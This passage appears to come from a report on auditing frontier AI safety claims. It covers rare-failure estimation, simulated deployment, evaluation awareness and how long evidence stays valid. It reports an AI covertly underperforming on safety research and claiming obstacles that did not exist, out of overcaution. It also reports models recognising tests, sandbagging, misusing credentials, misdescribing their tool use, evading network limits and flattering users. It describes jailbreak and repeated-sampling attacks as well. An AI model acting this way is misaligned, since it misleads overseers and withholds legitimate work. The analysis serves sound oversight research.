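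The limit also applies only to the kind of use that the testers sampled at random. If all 1,000 trials were harmful requests, it is a limit per harmful request, and the developer needs a separate estimate of how many such requests users make. If the testers left out some kind of use, running more of the same trials won't reveal failures in it. Suppose 2 per cent of real use is in languages that the testers didn't try, and the system fails in a tenth of those uses. That alone produces 200,000 failures in 100 million uses, and the testers could run 3 million trials in English without seeing any of them.

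Attackers cause a bigger problem because they choose the input. If one phrasing in a million gets past the safeguards, testing random phrasings would make the system look very safe. But an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time and share it with others. The developer therefore needs evidence of how hard the phrasing is to find, which is why Clymer and colleagues plot successes against the hours red-teamers spent.

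Attackers can also repeat the same request. A request that works once in 10,000 tries on average has a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 30,000 tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries, without tricks for evading safeguards, to five openly available models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query once, always choosing the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the queries. When it answered each query 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

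A model graded these answers, and even very rare false alarms add up across 10,000 answers. But if false alarms were about equally common for all five models, they could account for at most the 17.9 per cent seen with Olmo. Most of the increase for Llama therefore seems to be real.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Few testers can run millions of trials for each kind of failure, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, sample from that version, and correct for the change.

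For example, suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones, but 500 from the unsafe version would contain about 50. On average, the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce those 50 answers, so each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

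Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by altering the model's weights, without needing any examples of the failure to start from. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to make the altered model. The estimates were still rough. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events rarer than one in ten million. The larger of the two models they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a frontier model.

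Both methods require access to the weights and estimate how often the model fails on one fixed input. An auditor would still need to know how often people send that input or something like it. The exact wording also matters. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for variation between queries by extrapolating. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, take the ten riskiest, and fit a line showing how the worst case grows with the number of queries. They extend the line to forecast the worst case for a larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

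A factor of ten may be too much for a developer close to its limit. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the worst query's risk. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the safeguards. Their method is more useful for warning that failures are likely at scale than for proving that a failure rate is acceptably low.

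Testers can also search directly for rare failures. OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves, according to its *How we measure alignment*. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the agents picked the conditions that produced them.

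### Replaying real conversations

Developers can draw test inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, staff grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

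OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method once after the release. Across the models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

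Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many of the rates barely changed. The simulation predicted better when rates did change, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

It also greatly underestimated what Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums with its web browser but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model, and the real rate would then have been more than three times the limit. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

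The sample left out business customers, developers who connect their own software to the models, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to prefer a temporary chat, so the method is a poor fit for the example claim. In OpenAI's experiments, the method also couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

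Labs usually can't share private conversations with auditors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to detect a reported rate that is wrong by a factor of ten. For a closer check, the auditor could choose a random sample of private conversations and have the developer run it under supervision.

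### Tests that give different answers

Benchmark results can differ from performance in real use even when nobody is attacking the system. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

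*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. It also says that benchmark scores can differ from performance at work, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Epoch's tasks come from one workplace, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere. But a developer that relies on a benchmark score needs separate evidence that the score reflects what the model does in use.

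Tests of misbehaviour can also give conflicting results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI also tested whether the models would go beyond their authorised scope, and Astra did worse than Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

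Both results can be correct, because the two tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had based its test on the Hugging Face incident, so it may also have known better how to train against that kind of failure. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI recorded about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol, which suggests Astra behaves better in routine work. A claim that "the model stays within its authorised scope" needs evidence from each kind of situation it covers. An average of the three results would mean little unless we knew how common each situation is.

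### Models that recognise a test

Realistic tasks are not enough if the tested model differs from the deployed system. Their configurations may differ, for example because of a missing filter or a later update. The model may also behave differently during a test because of evaluation awareness, which means that it recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. One possible result is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

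Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it learn that a high score might lead its developers to remove the ability or block its release. OpenAI reports in its playbook that GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. In 52 per cent of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognised an alignment test. Apollo found no such signs in the counterfactual versions.

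The high scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag on those questions, but weaker evidence that it wouldn't sandbag elsewhere, since a model that suspects it is being tested for sandbagging has a reason to do well. Apollo couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the model had no tendency to sandbag or did well because it recognized the test.

Models can often recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations as tests or real use. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call "metagaming".

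| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column probably overstates the problem, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. The second column may understate it, because it includes only what the model wrote down.

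Evaluation awareness can make a test with no failures nearly uninformative. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 520 of 1,000 trials, only the other 480 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.3 to about 0.6 per cent. If it recognises 990, only ten are informative and the limit is 26 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the test puts no limit on the failure rate.

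Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about oversight obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points to one possible reason. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, which taught it to cheat. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but they could get it to misbehave in such ways by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Because the researchers trained this model to misbehave, the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is. But it does mean that an auditor who finds evaluation awareness can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

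The problem is growing. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo, which had early access, concluded that this made its tests "somewhat useless", as the AI news site Transformer put it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness that it was being tested.

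### Underperformance without a refusal

A model can also do poor work without any sign that it has recognised a test. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes much of the report OpenAI published in November.

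OpenAI confirmed the problem with pairs of coding tasks, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The code in each pair did the same thing and differed only in its names, comments and documentation. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

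Open refusals explain little of the gap. When OpenAI left them out, it shrank from 6 points to 5. When OpenAI also left out runs in which the model explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help, the gap was still 4.7 points. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence its own release. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about work that sounds harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger, which fits that explanation, but OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

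This is a problem for any test of dangerous abilities, because the tasks usually sound dangerous. Suppose a developer treats a model as safe if it completes fewer than 15 per cent of a set of biology tasks. A model with Astra's pattern could score 10 per cent when the tasks mention weapons, and 16 per cent when the same work is presented as vaccine research. Counting refusals would not reveal the difference, and an attacker would choose the innocent description. Developers should therefore test both versions and base an inability argument on the higher score.

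More realistic tests would not remove this fault, because it also occurred in real work. In 0.25 per cent of OpenAI staff's everyday requests about safety and alignment, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user. The rate was 0.11 per cent for requests about capabilities. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the sessions in which researchers first noticed the problem. AI agents that auditors use to read logs may behave the same way, and auditors could check for this by planting known faults for the agents to find.

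### Making tests harder to recognise

Replayed conversations are the most successful remedy so far for evaluation awareness, as the table shows. They are harder to use with agents, because a new model may run a command that the old one never ran, leaving no recorded response to replay. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the computer's responses. Williams and colleagues tested how realistic these simulations were by having another model pick the real run from a pair. At first, that model picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent after they gave the simulator the original run, the code, past responses and read-only access to network services, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

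That result depends on the judge, which was based on GPT-5.4. A newer model may detect inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed, and OpenAI warns that environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may be obviously fake to the next. Testers therefore have to repeat the measurement for each model.

Developers can also compare test results with what happens after release. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its test of obeying warnings also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though the rates it produced were wrong. But developers can check a forecast this way only once people are using the system, which makes the forecast poor grounds for release if a failure could kill many people.

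### From one system to the whole company

Even a perfectly representative test of one system supports claims only about that system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part or a simplified version of something as the whole. They argue that risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact, so auditors can't assess it by examining each component separately.

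An auditor who tests only a company's best-behaved system would be wrong to generalise the results to its other systems. For example, the main chat product may have strong classifiers while an older model, available to software developers, has none. If the company chooses which system to submit, the auditor should expect it to be one of the better-behaved ones.

A system can also be dangerous even when each of its parts is safe on its own, and only a test of the assembled system would reveal this. Suppose a classifier blocks any single message that asks for a dangerous procedure, and a planning tool splits large tasks into small questions. Each may pass its own test, yet the tool could break a dangerous request into 20 harmless-looking questions and put the answers together.

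A developer can likewise have good safeguards on its public product and poor security inside the company. The example claim could be true of the public system while a thief or a dishonest employee copies the model weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model without its classifiers and train away its refusals. An auditor would learn nothing about this risk from testing the public safeguards.

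### Models used only inside the company

A test before public release comes too late for staff who are already using the model. Internal models may also be more capable than public ones, run with fewer safeguards and have access to the company's own computers. Developers deliberately make some models without normal refusals. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used a "helpful-only" version of Claude to write their harmful test queries. The example claim covers only a "deployed system", so a developer could honestly defend it without mentioning these internal models.

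An audit limited to released products would miss internal models, which have been involved in some of the clearest failures. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training got around its lack of internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* recounts that the company had also taken a different unreleased model offline to build new safeguards after it misbehaved in internal use.

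Developers can test a model before giving it to staff. OpenAI replayed 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 agents to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. It predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. The results would not transfer directly to public use, since AI researchers use agents differently from most customers. For the same reason, a developer can't rely on tests with public conversations to judge internal use.

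### Is company-wide coverage worth the cost?

Qualified auditors are scarcer than money, which is probably not the main obstacle. Even an AAL-3 audit would cost less than each leading company would contribute to Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund. Each additional system examined takes up staff time and exposes more secrets. A team of fixed size would also have less time for each system, and a brief look at 40 systems could miss a fault that a month on one would reveal.

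Auditors can reduce this problem by examining the riskiest systems closely and sampling the rest. Suppose a company has 40 systems and each takes $200,000 to examine closely. Examining all of them would cost $8 million, while examining the five riskiest and seven chosen at random from the other 35 would cost $2.4 million. As with a sample of the developer's tests, auditors would probably find a widespread fault by examining the seven but could easily miss an isolated one, so they should always examine the riskiest systems.

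This approach depends on a complete list of systems, including internal and experimental ones. A developer that leaves a system off the list removes it from both groups, so the auditor should compare the list with computing records and staff accounts. Building the list takes little work compared with testing every system on it, and is worth doing even when the audit is narrow.

Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits concentrate on particular areas, provided that together they cover the whole company. Someone then has to keep track of what no auditor has examined. If one firm tests the products and another reviews information security, each may assume that the other is checking the models used by staff. A board committee, like the one that the White House accord requires to receive the reports, could be responsible for finding such gaps. Each auditor would also have to name the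 systems it left out, so that nobody reads an opinion on the chat product as an opinion on the company.

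## How long does evidence stay valid?

Evidence from an audit in March may be out of date by June, even if the auditor examined every system on the company's list. In those three months, staff may have retrained a model, loosened a filter and given a chatbot new tools without changing the product's name. Evidence that was accurate and representative in March may then describe a system no longer in use.

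### What changes while the name stays the same

Engineers call it configuration drift when a running system moves away from its recorded settings. A product changes most obviously through further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year under the same name.

A product can also change while the model's weights stay the same. Staff can edit the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message), adjust a filter, connect a tool or route some requests to another model. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 hands cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A claim about how much Opus 5.5 helps with biological weapons therefore depends partly on evidence about Opus 5, and on whether the system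 flags the right requests. Users may not notice the routing. InfoQ (2026) relayed complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was passing tasks to a smaller model and that this was visible only in detailed logs.

Evidence can also become outdated when a system gains new kinds of users. If a developer tests a system on office workers' requests and then sells it to university laboratories, the developer's estimate of how many biology questions are harmful no longer applies.

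New attack methods and better elicitation can overturn a conclusion about a system even if the system hasn't changed and a hash of the model weights still matches. A claim about the safeguards that was true in March may become false when someone discovers a new attack. If better elicitation reveals an ability that testers missed, the claim that the model lacked it was already false in March, and the developer also has to find out whether anyone has used that ability since.

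Clymer and colleagues point out that safeguards can weaken simply because more people attack them. If each attacker independently has a 1 per cent chance per month of finding a way through, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 18 per cent with 20 attackers and 87 per cent with 200.

### Updates that passed their tests

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

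OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It had also tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, partly because a new training signal based on users' ratings weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

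In 2026 Claude Code got worse without any change to the models' weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the surrounding software:

- On 4 March, staff lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after users complained.
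- On 26 March, staff released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model forgot why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, staff added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

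Customers who connected their own software directly to the models were unaffected. An auditor who tested the models through that connection would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. These faults affected quality rather than safety, but a prompt edit or a bug could weaken a safeguard in the same way.

Developers can re-test a product after an update. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 and published new results the same day. The model had launched in free ChatGPT 22 days earlier. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI gave a standard error of about one point for the new score. If the old score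 was equally uncertain, the fall is a little over two standard errors and probably not due to chance. Anyone relying on the 7 October results would have overestimated the model that people were using in November.

### Which evidence ages fastest?

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* ranks audits by how long their findings stay valid. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because attackers invent new methods and developers change the models. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and monitoring, last longer. Findings about governance last longest, because companies rarely change who has authority to make decisions.

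The ranking is plausible but rests on judgement, and OpenAI's recent history doesn't fit it well. In July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It told ETV Bharat that the team still existed and that its research leaders reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). On either account, an auditor who found out in June who was responsible for assessing these risks would have had to check again by August.

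The internal-audit paper notes that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 in 2025 and that such growth can change a company's risks long before the next annual audit. A product can also change while its models stay the same, as Claude Code did when its prompts and settings changed three times in six weeks.

Governance seems to change rarely but in large steps. The written safety policy may survive a reorganisation while the people who apply it leave, so evidence from interviews can expire before evidence from documents. One change can also affect a lot of other evidence. If a company dissolves the team that reruns its safety tests, an auditor can no longer assume that anyone will notice when the results go out of date. Annual governance audits still make sense, but auditors also need to do an immediate review when the company replaces someone who can stop a release or changes whom that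 person reports to.

### The example claim from March to June

A hypothetical developer claims that its safeguards keep serious help with biological weapons below 3 per cent of harmful requests. In March it sends the system 500 such requests and gets serious help with five, or 1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is below about 2.1 per cent.

In April, staff relax the filter's threshold because it has been blocking biology students. The developer saved the filter's scores in March, so it can work out that the filter would now let through 40 more of the requests, and it needs new answers only for those 40. Three of those answers give serious help, which brings the total to eight. The upper limit rises to about 2.9 per cent, which is just low enough for the claim to hold.

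In May, staff add web access. The model can now look up details it didn't know, so the March test of its ability without safeguards no longer shows the most help it could give. The grading also changes if the developer uses Clymer and colleagues' scale, because that scale compares each answer with what the same system would give without safeguards. In a full new test, the system gives serious help with nine of the 500 requests, and the upper limit reaches 3.1 per cent. The evidence no longer supports the claim, although neither change looked large. A further 500 requests with the same result would lower the limit to about 2.7 per cent, which would support the claim again.

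In June, outsiders publish a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. The developer applies it to the 1,000 requests and gets serious help with 300 of them. The claim is now false for attackers who know the method.

| Evidence | April: filter relaxed | May: web access added | June: jailbreak published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Stand | Stand | Stand |
| Ability without safeguards | Stands | Redo with web access | May result stands |
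| Filter and refusal test | Recalculate, with new answers where the filter no longer blocks | Redo | Redo with the new method |
| Red-team hours | Redo | Redo | Redo, starting with the new method |
| Test of account bans | Redo, since a looser filter flags fewer users | Check | Redo if the method avoids being flagged |
| Minutes approving the release | Stand for March, but don't cover the change | Same | Same |

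Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register for making these decisions. For each piece of evidence, the developer records the exact configuration, a review date and the components the evidence depends on. When a component changes, the response depends on the size of the change and the importance of the dependency:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A person reviews the evidence | Re-test | Evidence is invalid |
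| Relevant | No effect | A person reviews the evidence | Re-test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | A person reviews the evidence |

If the developer classed the April change as minor, it would have to repeat the red-team exercise but not the test of the model's ability without safeguards. Srivastava has not validated these rules in practice, and they leave two gaps. The register does not add up small changes, so 20 patches could each pass review but together weaken the safeguards considerably. It would also miss the June jailbreak, which changed none of the system's components, unless the developer had listed new attack methods as a separate trigger.

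### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is for an auditor to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system, and to lose its status automatically when these change materially. Staufer and colleagues also want reports to state when or under what conditions someone will repeat the evaluation. This remedy depends on the company telling the auditor about changes.

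An expiry date applies even if the company reports nothing, though any date is somewhat arbitrary. Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming also covered "immediate successors" within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable. It also points out that developers are deliberately improving planning and awareness of context, abilities the argument needs the model to lack. The internal-audit paper cites estimates that training compute grows four to five times a year and that major models appear about every 110 days. At those rates, one new model would appear within four months and training compute would grow to about 1.6 to 1.7 times its starting level, while a one-year certificate would still be valid after three new models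 had appeared.

Reviews triggered by events respond to what has happened, but a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance, according to the internal-audit paper. In the example, a review that began with the April change would have finished after staff added web access, so its conclusion would already have been out of date.

Automated monitoring is faster and spares staff repeated requests for documents. But it needs specialist engineers and large amounts of sensitive data, and somebody has to check the monitoring tools too. Brundage and colleagues would therefore use automated monitoring mainly for what changes fastest, such as settings and user behaviour, and examine governance once or twice a year.

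#### Dynamic safety cases

Aviation researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases, in which measurements from a system in use prompt changes to the argument for its safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the idea to AI by having the developer link each claim to measurements with alert thresholds, date all the evidence and compare each version with the last. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar practice called continuous recertification, in which changes in operating conditions can prompt a new safety evaluation.

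Clymer and colleagues' safety case shows how this could work for misuse. Red-teamers who stay on after release look for new methods on social media and black markets. The developer feeds their results into its risk model and has to act before its risk forecast for the coming month crosses the limit. That forecast must allow for a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is 10 units of expected harm a year. The system causes 2 units a year with working safeguards and would cause 60 a year, or 5 a month, without them. If the safeguards fail completely for one month, the year's total is about 6.8 units, which is within the limit. If they fail for two months, it is about 11.7. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the developer can respond as well as on how strong the safeguards are.

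A dynamic safety case is limited by its measurements. In April 2025, OpenAI could have connected all its release evaluations to such a case and still missed the sycophancy, because none of them measured it.

### What counts as a material change?

Developers and auditors have no agreed threshold for a material change, meaning one large enough to require review of an earlier conclusion. Brundage and colleagues contrast this with financial auditing, which has materiality thresholds. Accountants can express most errors in money, but developers and auditors have no common unit for comparing a looser filter, a new tool and a rise in coding ability. The same change can also matter for one claim and not for another. For example, web access may greatly affect what a system can contribute to weapons development but have no bearing on whether staff can steal its weights. The size of an edit also doesn't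 predict its effect, as the single line in Claude Code's prompt showed.

Developers' own policies leave the question open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that allows updates to safety cases "if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release, and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Researchers have proposed several more definite triggers:

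| Trigger | Proposed by | In the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component or the setting changes | Srivastava; Staufer and colleagues | Reacts in April and May | Many false alarms, and no reaction to new attacks |
| A measured ability or behaviour shifts | The review of DeepMind's safety case | Reacts once a test shows the rise | Misses whatever nobody measures |
| Something happens outside, such as a new threat | The review of DeepMind's safety case | Reacts in June | Somebody has to hear of it |
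| Forecast risk approaches the limit | Clymer and colleagues | May react in April, when the margin is already small | Depends on an uncertain risk model |

Forecast risk is closest to what a safety claim is about, but it takes the most work to estimate. A sensible arrangement would run a short automatic test after any change to a component and use the forecast to decide whether a full review is necessary. The developer would have to set the thresholds beforehand, since a company that has just released a popular feature has a reason to call the change minor.

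Sensitive triggers can cause frequent false alarms. If a developer checks 20 independent measurements every week, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any week. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors only in general terms to avoid overreacting to changes. Repeating a test before acting on its result would remove most of these false alarms.

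### Would constant re-testing do more harm than good?

Critics of frequent audits worry about "assurance fatigue", a term that appears in the internal-audit paper but comes from earlier work. Each audit takes weeks of preparation, interviews and follow-up, often by safety staff who would otherwise be fixing problems. Auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team.

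Re-testing can also delay repairs. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. If each repair had to wait for a week of tests, attackers would have an extra week to use each new attack. A strict re-testing rule would also have stopped OpenAI from changing GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night.

Most of this objection applies only to repeating every test after every change, which few people propose. If a developer made 100 changes a year and a full re-test took 200 hours of staff time, repeating everything would take 20,000 hours. If 80 of those changes needed only automatic tests, 15 needed 40 hours of work each and five needed the full re-test, the total would be 1,600 hours.

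Urgent repairs can also go ahead before the tests. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence that needs a re-test can support the existing permission to operate until a fixed deadline, but it can't support giving the system more authority. A developer could tighten a filter immediately and test it by the deadline, but would have to test before loosening the filter or adding a tool. Anthropic has adopted a similar distinction for Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and releases changes gradually if they might make the model less intelligent.

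Selective re-testing works only if the developer knows which evidence depends on which component. GPT-4o's changes each looked harmless on their own, and the Claude Code bug appeared only when users returned to an old session. The developer still needs to repeat the full set of tests from time to time, on the exact product customers use, to find dependencies it missed.

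## Which evidence rules from other fields carry over, and which need stable, comparable outputs?

A developer that re-tests a changed system has to decide whether it can compare the new result with the old one. Accountants, vehicle regulators and testing laboratories have rules for such comparisons, and for much else that AI auditors need. But they developed those rules for account books, cars and steel samples, and some of the rules depend on features that AI systems lack.

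An auditor counting tyres in a warehouse can rely on four features. The tyres stay the same, a recount gives the same number, everyone agrees on what counts as one tyre, and counting doesn't affect the tyres. A frontier AI system may lack all four. Developers change it often, its answers vary, there is no agreed unit of safety, and it may recognise a test and behave differently. In the table, "yes" means that the rule depends on the feature.

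| Rule | Object stays the same | Output repeats | Agreed unit | Subject doesn't react to the test | Use in AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and chain of custody | No | No | No | No | Largely intact |
| Confirmation from outside sources | No | No | No | No | Largely intact |
| Re-performance of controls | Partly | Partly | No | No | Largely intact |
| Documented reasoning | No | No | No | No | Largely intact |
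| Limits on conflicts of interest | No | No | No | No | Largely intact |
| Audit sampling | Yes | No | Partly | No | With changes |
| Materiality | No | No | Yes | No | With changes |
| Penetration testing | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | With changes |
| Type approval from one specimen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with comparable outputs |
| "Proven in use" failure rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only with comparable outputs |
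| Comparison between laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with comparable outputs |
| Year-on-year analysis | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only with comparable outputs |
| Ratings across companies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with comparable outputs |

### Rules about records and people

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways in which auditors gather evidence under the international standards: inspecting records, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning people who know the facts, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating procedures themselves. Solarova and colleagues consider these techniques a poor fit for systems that keep changing, because each establishes only that a control worked when the auditor looked. That criticism is fair when auditors use the techniques to judge how a model behaves, but they work much better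 for checking what a developer's staff did and whether its records are genuine.

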